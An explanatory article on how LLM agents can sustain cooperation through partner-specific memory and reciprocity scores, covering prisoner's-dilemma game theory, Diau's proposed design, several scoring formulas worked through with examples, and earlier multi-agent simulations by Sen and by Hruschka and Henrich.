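# Partner-specific memory and reciprocity scores in cooperation among LLM agents

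## Why agents that meet again can cooperate

In a group of agents built on large language models (LLMs), partner-specific memory is each agent's record of how each of the others has treated it, which it consults before dealing with them again. An agent can also condense this record into one number per partner, a reciprocity score, and use it to decide whom to help, keep or drop. Egil Diau argued in 2025 that such records and scores are enough to hold a cooperative network together without central rules, but did not simulate this. Other researchers have tested the idea or parts of it in simulations, with conflicting results. Cooperation lasted in some simulations, but in others it collapsed once agents could see their partners' histories.

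The reasoning comes from game theory and is decades older than LLMs. Two parties who will meet again have something to lose by cheating each other today.

### How the past reaches an LLM agent

An LLM takes a text, called the prompt, and produces a text in reply. An LLM agent is a program that describes a situation to the model in a prompt, reads the reply as a choice of action, carries out the action and sends a new prompt. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into the model and the code around it, called the harness. The book represents the model as a function that turns a prompt into an answer and keeps nothing afterwards. The model's parameters do not change when it answers, so the next prompt must include anything that should carry over from one call to the next.

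Commercial services work this way too. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer guide, describes the interface to the company's models as stateless, which means the developer resends the whole conversation with every request. A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers hold a conversation between requests, but it expires after five minutes of inactivity.

An LLM agent therefore remembers a partner only if its designer arranges it. The harness has to save a partner record, which is whatever the agent stores about past dealings with one particular partner, and copy that record, or a score calculated from it, into the prompt. This can take very little text. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had the models play a repeated game. In their first experiment, the prompt gave only the rules and the previous round's choices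 and points for both sides. In another experiment, over ten rounds, the prompt included the entire history so far, so a few added lines gave the same models a longer memory. The number of past rounds that an agent can see when it decides is its history length.

### The prisoner's dilemma

To study cooperation, researchers need a situation in which helping costs something. The usual choice is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the Rand Corporation in 1950 and which owes its name to a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker about two arrested accomplices. Two players choose at the same time. To cooperate is to pay a cost that benefits the partner, and to defect is to withhold that help for one's own gain. With the customary payoffs, an agent earns:

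| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection earns more in both cases, so an agent that cares only about its own points should defect whatever it expects the partner to do. Two agents that reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that this argument doesn't assume the partner is rational; each player only has to know its own payoffs. Taking turns exploiting each other also earns less than mutual cooperation, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5.

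Recent LLMs mostly follow this argument when they play a game only once. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instructed six models to maximize their own points in four one-shot dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The newer models almost always defected. The older GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions, but far less often in a game about contributing to a common pot.

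### When another round may follow

Now let the same two agents play repeatedly, and let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the present one. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average: two rounds if δ is 0.5, five if it is 0.8. (Pal and Mallela's group report the chance of stopping instead, so their 0.01 is a δ of 0.99.)

Take a partner that never forgives. It cooperates until the agent defects once, and from then on it defects for good. Game theorists call this strategy GRIM. An agent that always cooperates with GRIM earns 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects at once earns 5, and afterwards it can do no better than 1 per round, which makes 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

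3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

When δ is 0.8, cooperation earns 15 points and defection earns 9. When δ is 0.2, cooperation earns 3.75 and defection earns 5.25, and when δ is 0.5, both earn 6. Delaying defection to a later round does not change which choice earns more, because the agent faces the same comparison in every round it reaches.

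The calculation assumes that nobody knows which round is the last. In a known last round, players do better by defecting because they have no future cooperation to lose. The same reasoning then applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. LLMs do not seem to reason like this. When Pal and colleagues told their five models that a game would last exactly ten rounds, four cooperated to the end and GPT-5 defected only in the tenth. When the researchers raised the chance of stopping after each round from 1% to 50%, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 kept to the same strategy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 grew less cooperative. The wording of the prompt could matter more than either a known last round or the chance of stopping. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made three of the five models defect almost always in a repeated game in which they had been cooperating.

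The 0.5 threshold describes incentives, but an LLM agent may still cooperate below it or defect above it. Even for players who calculate perfectly, reaching the threshold makes cooperation possible but not certain. Tewolde and colleagues note that two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only one to change.

### Tit-for-tat and the price of a mistake

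GRIM deters cheating well, but a single defection ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which is milder, cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organized, in which game theorists entered programs to play the prisoner's dilemma against one another. It won the second even though all the entrants had seen the results of the first. An agent using tit-for-tat needs to remember only its partner's last move.

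Tit-for-tat is milder, so it deters defection less. An agent that defects once against it and then goes back to cooperating gets 5 instead of 3 in that round and 0 instead of 3 in the next, after which tit-for-tat cooperates again. The agent gains 2 now and loses 3 a round later, so cooperating throughout is at least as good only if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. The lower threshold of 0.5 applies against the harshest possible partner.

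Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents, A and B, have cooperated for nine rounds, and A defects by accident in the tenth. In round eleven, B copies the defection while A copies B's cooperation. They swap in round twelve and keep alternating, one getting 5 points and the other 0, until a second accident either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting. If accidents keep occurring, however rarely, the pair ends up spending equal time in all four possible outcomes, for a long-run average of (3 + 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points per round, the same as if both chose their moves by coin toss. A pair of GRIM agents does worse, because one accidental defection leaves them getting 1 point each per round.

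LLM agents do play such strategies. In the first experiment by Pal and colleagues, which ran fifty trials for each possible outcome of the previous round, GPT-4o behaved like GRIM and cooperated only after mutual cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only when it had cooperated and the partner had not. Two agents with this rule would return to cooperation immediately after mutual defection, but a single slip would lead them into the same alternation as A and B. Llama 3.3 was more lenient and cooperated in 13 of the 50 trials in which the partner had just exploited it.

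This kind of leniency is one known remedy. Generous tit-for-tat leaves some defections unpunished. For these payoffs, it can safely forgive up to one defection in three, according to a formula by Per Molander that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. An agent that forgives more than that invites exploitation. (The encyclopedia entry states the limit as 25%, which does not follow from the formula.)

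The other remedy is to judge a partner by more than its last move. In one tournament, where each move had a 10% chance of being altered, tit-for-tat finished sixth out of twenty-one. A program that retaliated only after two defections in a row did better, and so did two programs that estimated from past moves how responsive the opponent was. In 1998, Tzafestas proposed a strategy that tracks the opponent's cooperativeness over a window of recent moves and cooperates or defects depending on whether that measure passes a threshold, which amounts to a reciprocity score. Averaging over several rounds softens the effect of one accident, but it also delays the response to a partner that has really stopped cooperating.

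### Direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity and partner choice

The cooperation described so far is direct reciprocity, in which an agent helps a partner because that partner has helped it. In indirect reciprocity, the agent helps because the partner has helped others. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) gives an example where the two lead to different choices. Alice has had good dealings with Bob but notices that he defects against other people. When they next meet, she would cooperate under direct reciprocity but defect under indirect reciprocity.

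In their model, every player holds every other in good or bad standing and cooperates with those in good standing. Under pure direct reciprocity, Alice revises Bob's standing only after her own dealings with him, while under pure indirect reciprocity she also revises it whenever he deals with a third party. Let δ be the chance that a given pair in the group meets again. If a player who cooperates loses c and the partner gains b, direct reciprocity can sustain full cooperation only when δ exceeds c/b, and δ falls as the number of possible partners grows. Indirect reciprocity can work even when a given pair seldom meets, as long as bystanders observe interactions accurately enough.

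For LLM agents, the practical difference between direct and indirect reciprocity is where the information comes from. An agent can record how a partner treats it from its own dealings, but to learn how that partner treats others it needs gossip (reports that one agent passes to another about a third) or a record open to all. Both kinds of reciprocity can use the same arithmetic. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes the "image score" of Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, which rises by one point each time a person helps and drops by one each time the person refuses; others help only those whose score is positive. An agent could keep the same score using only its own dealings, which would support direct reciprocity. If it also counts gossip, it combines direct and indirect reciprocity.

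Partner choice differs from reciprocity in that an agent decides whom to interact with, not just how to treat a partner. This includes adding and cutting ties, which are links that make two agents likely to meet again. The simplest version lets an agent sit out a round of the prisoner's dilemma for a payoff between 1 and 3, say 2. Sitting out is then the best move against an expected defector, while playing brings at least 3 against an expected cooperator, so defection is no longer always the best move. The option does not guarantee cooperation, because two wary agents may both sit out forever. In experiments with people, Orbell and Dawes (1993) found that participants who could sit out earned more on average than those who had to play.

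Leaving a defector is better than retaliating in one respect, because the wronged agent doesn't have to defect and risk starting a cycle of retaliation. But the threat of leaving deters defection only if the defector can't easily find an equally good partner. A defector that finds a new, trusting partner every round earns 5 points each time, while an agent in a pair that keeps cooperating earns 3, so cooperation isn't the better choice at any continuation probability. Leaving is an effective punishment when potential new partners are scarce, slow to trust strangers, or aware of the defector's past behavior. An agent that leaves a good partner over one accidental defection loses the benefits of future cooperation with that partner, just as an agent playing GRIM does.

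### "Stable" and "without central rules"

Here, cooperation is stable if the share of decisions in which agents cooperate (the cooperation rate) stays high over many rounds. A group that settles into steady defection does not meet this definition, and ten rounds of unbroken cooperation are only weak evidence of stability. The definition describes what happened in a simulation. It is weaker than stability in game theory, which requires a strategy to withstand newcomers who play differently.

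"Without central rules" means that no authority assigns partners, publishes ratings or punishes. The question goes back to Axelrod (1981), who asked in *The emergence of cooperation among egoists* when cooperation will emerge "without central authority". Agents meet this condition if they keep private scores and gossip about one another, but not if a platform posts everyone's average rating. Tewolde and colleagues similarly distinguish repetition, which they call naturally decentralized, from two other devices they tested: mediators that choose for the players and contracts that enforce payments. Yet in their repeated games, the experimenters still decide who plays whom. Such an experiment can show whether a record of past rounds supports cooperation between assigned partners, but not whether agents would form a cooperative network by their own choices.

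## How the proposed design turns records into scores and choices

Diau set out the design in two papers from May 2025. *The Cognitive Foundations of Economic Exchange* (Diau, 2025) opens with the textbook story that economies began with barter, for which anthropologists have found little evidence. On Diau's reading of their work, people in early societies gave, received and returned gifts within lasting relationships before they had markets or contracts. Diau asks what an individual must be able to do for such exchange to last, and tries to answer precisely enough that a programmer could build those abilities into artificial agents.

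### Three abilities and three components

The proposed design relies on three abilities. Individual recognition is the ability to tell partners apart over time, so that an agent can connect each partner with its past behavior. Reciprocal credence is a graded belief that a partner will return help, which the agent updates as it learns more. Cost–return sensitivity is the ability to notice when one side keeps benefiting more than the other, and to adjust one's own help accordingly.

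Diau introduces reciprocal credence as a narrower replacement for "trust", which people also use for moral commitment, emotional closeness and the reliability of banks. Credence governs whether an agent starts or continues to cooperate with a partner. It can draw on the agent's own dealings with the partner, what the agent has seen or heard of the partner's behavior toward others, and expectations that come with a role or situation. It therefore covers both direct and indirect reciprocity, and an agent can hold some credence in a stranger.

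Credence and cost–return sensitivity can conflict. An agent may be quite sure that a partner will return its favors and still lose from the exchange, because it gives large favors and gets small ones back.

As evidence, Diau cites studies finding that chimpanzees and bonobos remember companions for decades, and that chimpanzees return grooming after delays of several days and prefer to work with partners who have helped them before. Other cited studies find that children selectively help people who have acted helpfully by the age of 14 months, and avoid helping someone who has tried to harm another person by the age of three. These findings make it plausible that animals that reciprocate have all three abilities. But the design depends on the abilities being sufficient, which the findings can't show, because apes and children also have relatives, ranks and a group that they cannot easily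 leave. Diau also lists the finding about three-year-olds with the evidence on direct experience, but it concerns indirect reciprocity.

Diau (2025), in *Reciprocity as the Foundational Substrate of Society*, restates the abilities as components of an LLM agent:

| Ability | Component | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Individual recognition | Partner-specific memory | Keeps a structured record of outcomes for each partner |
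| Reciprocal credence | Reciprocal evaluation | Scores each partner on cooperation and defection |
| Cost–return sensitivity | Behavioral updating | Helps less when a partner keeps exploiting it, and more when the returns are good |

The restatement is simpler than the original. Diau still mentions "contextual signals" when describing how an agent should evaluate a partner, but the plan for a first simulation includes only basic scoring of cooperation against defection, so its agents would practice only direct reciprocity.

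### A prediction and its limits

Diau writes that agents with these components can "self-organize into cooperative networks" without central coordination. Both papers leave this prediction to future simulations. Those proposed in the first paper would vary memory limits, scores and payoff differences to show how each affects cooperation. Those proposed in the second would test whether stable reciprocal patterns emerge at all.

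The word "networks" goes furthest beyond what Diau specifies. An agent uses the score to decide whether to start or continue cooperating with a partner, but Diau gives no rule for how agents find partners or when they should leave one.

Diau limits the first paper's framework to partners who know each other in small groups. It doesn't explain cooperation between anonymous members of a large population, which Diau thinks requires further mechanisms, such as third-party punishment or reputations that spread. Diau also leaves cooperation between agents with no shared history to later research. In the second paper, Diau adds that informal reciprocity depends on dense familiarity and continuous exchange, and that it becomes "fragile, coercive, and exclusionary" as groups grow.

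Diau addresses this by treating reciprocity between partners as the first of three stages. In the second stage, habits of reciprocity become norms that a whole population shares. In the third, norms become institutions, which Diau proposes to simulate as fixed rules that every agent must obey. Those would be central rules, so the claim that agents can do without them applies only to the first two stages. Researchers can test only the first stage with partner records and scores.

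### Keeping a running balance

Neither paper gives a formula for the score, so anyone who builds such agents has to choose one. Two agents with the same partner record can reach opposite decisions if they score it differently. For example, a partner might cooperate three times, defect once and then cooperate again.

The simplest score is a running balance of help and refusals. If an agent kept Nowak and Sigmund's image score using only its own dealings, this partner's score would be 1, 2, 3, 2 and 3 over the five rounds. The agent helps as long as the score is positive. The score can grow without limit, so a partner that has helped a hundred times can then refuse a hundred times before the agent stops helping.

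Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*, avoid this by counting only defections, and by counting them on both sides. Their agent cooperates as long as

(partner's defections) − (own defections) ≤ Δ,

where Δ is the agent's tolerance. In the example, the difference is 0 for three rounds, rises to 1 with the refusal and stays there. An agent with a tolerance of 1 keeps helping throughout. After a second refusal the difference is 2, so the agent refuses once in return, which brings the difference back to 1, and then it helps again. With a tolerance of 0 and no mistakes, the rule amounts to tit-for-tat.

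Because the agent's own defections also count, the rule comes close to cost–return sensitivity. It also sustains cooperation despite mistakes far better than tit-for-tat. If 1% of moves go wrong, Li and colleagues' formula gives a cooperation rate of about 98.7% for two agents with a tolerance of 1, while two tit-for-tat agents end up cooperating in half of rounds. Against a partner that always defects, the agent loses two rounds and then stops helping. In the long run, no partner can earn more than the agent.

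People may keep a similar running balance. Li and colleagues had 172 participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for at least 20 rounds, and compared their choices with those of eight strategies. When the experimenters altered 10% of moves at random, only the running balance matched a substantial share of participants in all 20 rounds. Without altered moves, all eight strategies matched participants equally well. The evidence for the running balance is weaker than it looks because participants saw, before every decision, how often each player had cooperated so far, which is most of the information the rule needs.

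Such an account can record how much each act matters instead of counting whole acts. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) describes agents, trained by trial and error, that add up how much another agent's actions have affected their prospects and subtract their own influence on that agent. Returning a favor or a harm moves the balance back toward zero. Earlier programs that kept accounts of help used related methods.

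A running balance can also track how consistently two players make the same choice, rather than how helpful they are. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a counter that starts at zero, rises by one when both players make the same choice and falls by one when they differ, except that a mismatch at the maximum resets it to zero. The agent cooperates only when the counter is at its maximum. Two agents with a maximum of 3 begin by defecting three times, which counts as agreement, and cooperate from the fourth round. If one of them then defects by accident, both defect for three more rounds before cooperating again.

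A higher maximum slows that recovery but makes the agent harder to exploit. If helping costs c and brings the partner b, the rule is an equilibrium once the maximum reaches c/(b − c). When b is only 1.2 times c, the maximum must be at least 5. With a maximum of 3, a partner that always defects still gets help every fourth round, and Zhang and colleagues found that such defectors then had the advantage over agents using the rule. When only the two balances competed, the one Li's group proposed did slightly better. Its weakness is that agents that always cooperate can spread unnoticed among its users, and defectors can then exploit them.

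A balance has a drawback for partner choice that does not arise between fixed partners. Under the rule of Li and colleagues, an agent evens out the balance by retaliating, so an agent that leaves instead never evens it out. If both sides occasionally refuse by accident, the balance moves up and down at random and sooner or later exceeds any fixed tolerance. An agent that leaves at that point will eventually lose every good partner it has.

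### Comparing a partner with its own recent past

Older acts can also drop out of the score altogether. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, use a moving window of this kind. Coopetition is their field's word for relationships in which parties cooperate to create something of value and compete over who gets it, such as those between Apple and the developers of iPhone apps. In their model, an actor chooses how much to cooperate on a continuous scale, and a partner reacts to the change from the actor's recent average:

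response = ρ × tanh(κ × (latest action − average of the last k actions)).

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1, so even an extreme act provokes a limited reaction. The number κ sets how sharply the partner reacts to small changes. The number ρ sets how strongly the partner reacts overall, and it grows with the partner's dependence on the actor. In Pant and Yu's example, a developer who depends heavily on a platform has a ρ of about 0.9, and a developer with other options has a ρ of about 0.3.

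For the partner that helps three times and then refuses, the formula gives 0 for steady help and −0.76 for the refusal, with help = 1, refusal = 0, a window of three, and κ and ρ both set to 1. If the partner then helps again, the response is +0.32, so a partner that lapses and returns gets a warmer response than one that never lapsed. If it keeps refusing instead, the responses to the four refusals are −0.76, −0.58, −0.32 and 0, so the agent reacts to the fourth as it would to a loyal partner.

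Pant and Yu acknowledge that when behavior declines gradually, the average declines with it and hides the change. They recommend a fixed baseline where explicit standards of service exist. With a baseline of 0.5, every helpful act in the example gives +0.46 and every refusal −0.46. A fixed baseline is better for an agent that has to decide which partners to keep, because the agent needs to know how helpful a partner is, not just whether the partner has changed.

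The model includes a separate trust level that scales the response. Trust rises at a rate of 0.10 after good signals and falls at 0.30 after bad ones. Pant and Yu tried 15,625 combinations of settings, and cooperation was an equilibrium in 97.5% of them. In 87.9%, it recovered from an isolated defection within twice the length of the window. Negative signals always led to negative responses and no response exceeded 1, which they also count as successes, but both results follow from using tanh. The simulated actors solve equations to maximize their own utility, so the results are weak evidence of how an LLM would behave with such a score in its prompt.

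### Averages that fade

The remaining two formulas estimate how likely a partner is to help, so they match reciprocal credence most closely. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) gave both to LLM agents that negotiated repeatedly with the same counterparts.

A moving average with decay needs only the old score and the newest evidence:

new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × newest evidence.

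The evidence is 1 for help, 0 for refusal, or a number in between. Suppose λ is 0.7 and a new partner's score starts at 0.5. The first helpful act raises the score to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. Two more raise it to 0.83, and a refusal then lowers it to 0.7 × 0.83 = 0.58.

The beta reputation system works from counts. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed it for online commerce, where buyers and sellers are often strangers and can seldom go to court. It treats a partner as having some unknown chance of behaving well and, before any dealings, regards every value of that chance as equally likely (a uniform prior). After r good acts and s bad ones, the expected chance of a good act is

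score = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

With no evidence, the score is 1/2. Seven good acts and one bad one give a score of 8/10. The counts also show how much evidence there is, which the score leaves out. A partner that has helped once in two interactions and one that has helped a hundred times in two hundred both score 0.5, but another refusal lowers the first partner's score to 0.4 and barely changes the second's.

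This basic form assumes that a partner's chance of behaving well never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. A partner that turns hostile after a long good record would therefore keep a high score for some time. To address this, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor before adding each new act. At a factor of 1 the agent forgets nothing, and at 0 only the latest act counts. Sarker and colleagues used 0.9. With that factor, the three helpful acts in the example give a good count of 0.81 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.71 and a score of 3.71/4.71, or 0.79. The refusal then reduces the good count to 2.44 and adds a bad count of 1, which lowers the score to 3.44/5.44, or 0.63.

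| | Helps | Helps | Helps | Refuses | Helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in defections (agent keeps helping) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Response with a window of three | – | 0 | 0 | −0.76 | 0.32 |
| Moving average with decay | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Beta score | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

### Forgetting and the cut-off

To make a choice, the agent must compare a score with something. Suppose it drops any partner whose score falls below 0.5. Neither average leads it to drop the partner in the example after the first refusal, although tit-for-tat would have retaliated at that point. A second refusal in a row would have lowered the moving average to 0.41, and the agent would have dropped the partner. The beta score would still have been 0.52, and would have fallen below the cut-off, to 0.45, only after a third refusal.

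As the relationship goes on, the two scores differ more in how much weight they give the newest act. In the moving average, that weight is always 0.3, so two refusals in a row bring any partner's score below 0.5, however long its good record. In the beta score, the weight is one third at the first meeting and only about one twelfth once the counts have stopped growing. After a very long good record, the beta score falls below 0.5 only after seven refusals in a row.

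This patience protects good partners from being dropped over accidents. If a well-meaning partner's help fails by accident in 10% of rounds, its first two failures in a row come after about 110 rounds on average. An agent using the moving average would drop the partner then, or earlier after an unlucky run of scattered failures.

But a partner can also exploit that patience by repeatedly helping twice and then refusing once. Its moving average never drops below 0.52 and its beta score stays higher, so with either score the agent keeps the partner and continues to help. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the partner earns 3, 3 and 5 points in each cycle, an average of 3.67, while the agent averages 2. Against tit-for-tat, the same pattern would earn the partner only 2.67 points per round, less than the 3 it would get by always helping. The running balance of Li's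 group would also stop this exploitation, because a refusal stays in the balance until the agent answers it.

Under the moving average, raising the cut-off to 0.6 would make the agent drop this partner. It would also make the agent drop the partner in the first example at its only refusal, when the score was 0.58. No setting removes this conflict, because the agent cannot tell an accident from a deliberate refusal using a single score.

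When a partner's score falls below the cut-off, the agent can either stop helping until the score recovers or cut the tie, and whether cooperation resumes can depend on which it does. Suppose the partner has helped three times and then refused twice by accident, so the moving average stands at 0.41. If the agent only stops helping, it refuses in the next round, but the partner helps because its own score for the agent is still high. This raises the agent's score for the partner to 0.58, and both cooperate again. If the agent cuts the tie at 0.41, the partner has no chance to raise its score by helping.

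### The score of a stranger

The starting value determines whether cooperation begins. Two agents that give strangers a score below their cut-off will refuse each other at the first meeting, lower each other's scores and go on refusing. If the starting value and the cut-off are both 0.5, the agents can begin cooperating, but one refusal at the first meeting, even by mistake, lowers the moving average to 0.35 and the beta score to 0.33. The same refusal after three helpful acts would leave both scores above the cut-off.

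Pant and Yu found a similar dependence in their model. Cooperation was an equilibrium in at least 95% of their settings when initial trust was 0.6 or higher and actors reciprocated reasonably strongly. When both were at the lowest values tested, cooperation was an equilibrium in only 44% of settings.

A generous starting score also gives defectors a reason to change their names. Jøsang and Ismail observe that a participant can escape a bad record this way. If a new name starts at 0.5 and the old one has fallen to 0.41, a defector gains by switching. Individual recognition therefore requires more than good records. Agents also need names that partners cannot change, or must give newcomers a score so low that a new name isn't worth taking.

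The formula also determines what happens to the score of a partner the agent no longer meets. A moving average stays the same because no new evidence arrives. In Sarker and colleagues' version of the beta system, the old counts shrink after every game even if the agent has learned nothing new, so a bad score drifts back toward 0.5 without reaching it. An agent would therefore give a former partner another chance in time if its cut-off were slightly below 0.5, but not if it were exactly 0.5.

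### Who judges whether an act was helpful

The program running a prisoner's dilemma records whether a partner cooperated, but most dealings are less clear. Jøsang and Ismail let an agent record a partly satisfactory act by adding 0.5 to each count. They also suggest giving valuable transactions more weight, so that a partner cannot earn a high score through trivial favors and then cheat when much is at stake. They recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built through honest sales and by rating each other favorably.

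Jøsang and Ismail hold that reputation is subjective, so ratings of this sort depend on who gives them. When an agent receives gossip, their system discounts each report according to the reputation of the agent that made it, and ignores reports from agents without a good record. They describe a central server that collects the feedback, but note that the arithmetic works just as well if each agent keeps its own counts, as Diau's design requires.

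Sarker and colleagues compared three arrangements that assign different parts of this work to the LLM. For the beta score, the LLM reads the transcript of a negotiation and counts each counterpart's good and bad acts, noting the rounds in which they occurred. Ordinary code then turns the counts into a score. The instructions define a bad act narrowly, for example as breaking a commitment or rejecting a deal on grounds that contradict an earlier endorsement. Firm bargaining doesn't count against a counterpart. Each negotiation adds one unit of evidence in total, so twenty small offenses reported from one negotiation cannot ruin a counterpart's score. For the same reason, a high-stakes negotiation counts no more than a minor one.

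In another arrangement, the model fills in a rubric of five measures, weights them and updates the moving average without help from code. One measure is how often a counterpart voted against proposals that failed by the narrowest margin. The researchers note that an honest party who rejects a bad deal and a saboteur who blocks a good one get the same score on this measure.

In the third arrangement, the model picks its own criteria and writes down a rating, much as agents in RepuNet rate partners and cut ties. A model can take account of circumstances that no list of offenses covers, such as a refusal that was fair retaliation. But its standards shift. When Sarker and colleagues asked the models which criteria they had used and how heavily they had weighted them, between 27% and 35% of the weight moved to different criteria from one negotiation to the next. Two ratings of 0.7 for the same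 partner may therefore measure different things, and averaging them over time does not fix that.

The model also has to act on the score. Diau wants agents to use "prompt-level reasoning", so the model determines how much weight the score gets. A fixed cut-off in the harness would guarantee that a low score has consequences, but the model would no longer make the choice itself. Without a cut-off, even an accurate score may have little effect on behaviour, as Sarker and colleagues found when they tested trust scores carried from one negotiation to the next.

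## Earlier programs that kept accounts of help

Researchers were simulating agents that kept records of their partners in the 1990s. In these programs, a formula or a short list of rules turned the record into a choice, so a low score always affected what the agent did.

### A chance of helping that depends on cost and balance

*Reciprocity* (Sen, 1996) begins by objecting to tit-for-tat because, outside the prisoner's dilemma, usually one party helps and the other benefits, and favors differ in size. In Sen's example, A spends five minutes collecting B's photographs, then asks B for a lift to the airport, which will take B two hours. Under tit-for-tat, B should agree because A helped last time.

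Sen's agents take the size of the favor into account. When a partner asks for help, an agent agrees with probability

1 / (1 + exp((cost − β × average cost − balance) / τ)).

The cost is the work this favor would add for the agent, and the average cost is that of the agent's usual tasks. The balance is the total work the agent has saved through this partner's help, minus the total work it has done to help the partner. The number β sets how much an agent will do for a stranger. At a balance of zero, the agent has a 50% chance of agreeing to a favor that costs β times its average task. The number τ sets how random the decision is. When τ is close to zero, the agent accepts almost every request below that cost and refuses almost every request above it.

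The random element gets cooperation started. If agents helped only those who had already helped them, nobody would go first.

Sen tested the rule on simulated couriers. Each agent collects packets one at a time from a depot and delivers them along one of four roads, one to three units away. An agent can ask another that is about to take the same road to carry its packet. A delivery three units away costs 6, counting the return trip. An agent that is going there anyway pays only 3 extra to take a second packet, so the favor costs it 3 and saves its partner 6. With Sen's settings (β = 0.5, τ = 0.75) and an average delivery cost of 4, the chance of agreeing is:

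| Cost of the favor | Balance −3 | Balance 0 | Balance +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 79% | over 99% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 21% | 94% |

Suppose an agent spends 3 on a favor that saves its partner 6. Until the partner returns a favor, the helper has a balance of −3 and refuses nearly every request. Once each has done the other one such favor, both have a balance of +3. *Believing others* (Sen, 2002) corrects the earlier paper by noting that one agent's balance is not the negative of the other's. Two agents that keep trading favors soon agree to almost every request.

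Sen compared these reciprocating agents with agents that always help, selfish agents that ask for help but never give it, and agents that work alone. In groups of a single type, the agents that always helped did best, traveling about a third less than those working alone, and reciprocating agents did almost as well. In groups of 100 agents with 500 deliveries each, where 5% to 50% of the agents were selfish, the selfish agents did better than they would have alone but worse than the reciprocating agents.

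However, selfish agents did better than reciprocating agents when each had only a few deliveries to make. A selfish agent can get a favor or two from each reciprocating agent before its balance with that agent is too low to get more. If it has few packets to deliver, those favors cover most of its work. Reciprocating agents need time to recover what they lose this way.

Tit-for-tat agents had average costs less than 5% lower than those of reciprocating agents, but they shared the work much less evenly. Tit-for-tat agents kept helping a partner no matter how much help it already owed them. Sen doubted that such a group would stay together, though the agents in the simulation could not leave or change their strategy.

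The rule also fails to count refusals. If a selfish agent turns down a request before asking for anything itself, the other agent still treats it as a stranger. Sen suggested subtracting something from the balance for each refusal.

### Caution and gossip

In the 2002 paper, Sen varied a parameter, β, that set how generous the agents were to strangers. With β at 0.5, reciprocating agents did better than selfish ones until about 80% of the group was selfish. With β at 2, selfish agents did better in every mixture. At that setting, an agent has an even chance of doing a stranger a favor that costs 8. Every favor in the task costs less than that, so the agent agrees to almost all of them until the partner has received far more help than it has returned. But when only 10% of agents were selfish, both types did better with the higher β, because reciprocating agents found one another more reliably.

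Sen used gossip to make generosity less risky. Each reciprocating agent added up the balances that all the others reported for a partner, instead of using only its own. This sharply reduced what selfish agents could gain, as long as the selfish agents reported honestly. When they colluded by disparaging helpful agents and praising one another, they overwhelmed the reciprocating agents once they made up more than about 20% of the group. The reciprocating agents then did about 75% more work than if they had ignored everyone.

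Sen's remedy was to count reports only from agents with which the listener had a favorable balance. With this rule, in a group where half the agents were colluding liars, the reciprocating agents averaged a cost of 1,630 for 500 deliveries and the liars 1,944, compared with about 2,000 for working alone. Reciprocating agents moved ahead after about 100 deliveries each instead of about 500, although the liars regained the lead when the group grew to 500 agents. The remedy assumes that helpful agents are honest, but Sen points out that a helpful agent might have reason to lie, for example to keep a good partner to itself.

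### A few favored partners

Sen's agents choose whom to help but not whom to meet. *Friendship, cliquishness, and the emergence of cooperation* (Hruschka and Henrich, 2006) added partner choice. Each agent keeps a list of up to three partners, with one number for each. In every round of a prisoner's dilemma, the program first tries to pair agents that list each other, then pairs the rest at random.

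The score starts at 0 and is a moving average, with decay, of the agent's payoff from each round as a share of the highest possible payoff. The agent cooperates with all partners on its list whatever their scores, apart from occasional errors, and removes a partner whose score falls below a threshold. With a randomly assigned partner, it cooperates if it has a free place on its list. If the list is full, it defects with a probability that Hruschka and Henrich call cliquishness.

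Suppose the old score and the new evidence have equal weight, the threshold is 0.15, and cooperating gives the partner twice what the cooperator gives up. Mutual cooperation then counts as 0.67 and being exploited as 0. A partner with a long record of cooperation has a score of about 0.67. Three defections in a row lower the score to 0.33, 0.17 and then 0.08, so the agent drops the partner after the third. If the partner had cooperated only once before, the agent would drop it after the second defection.

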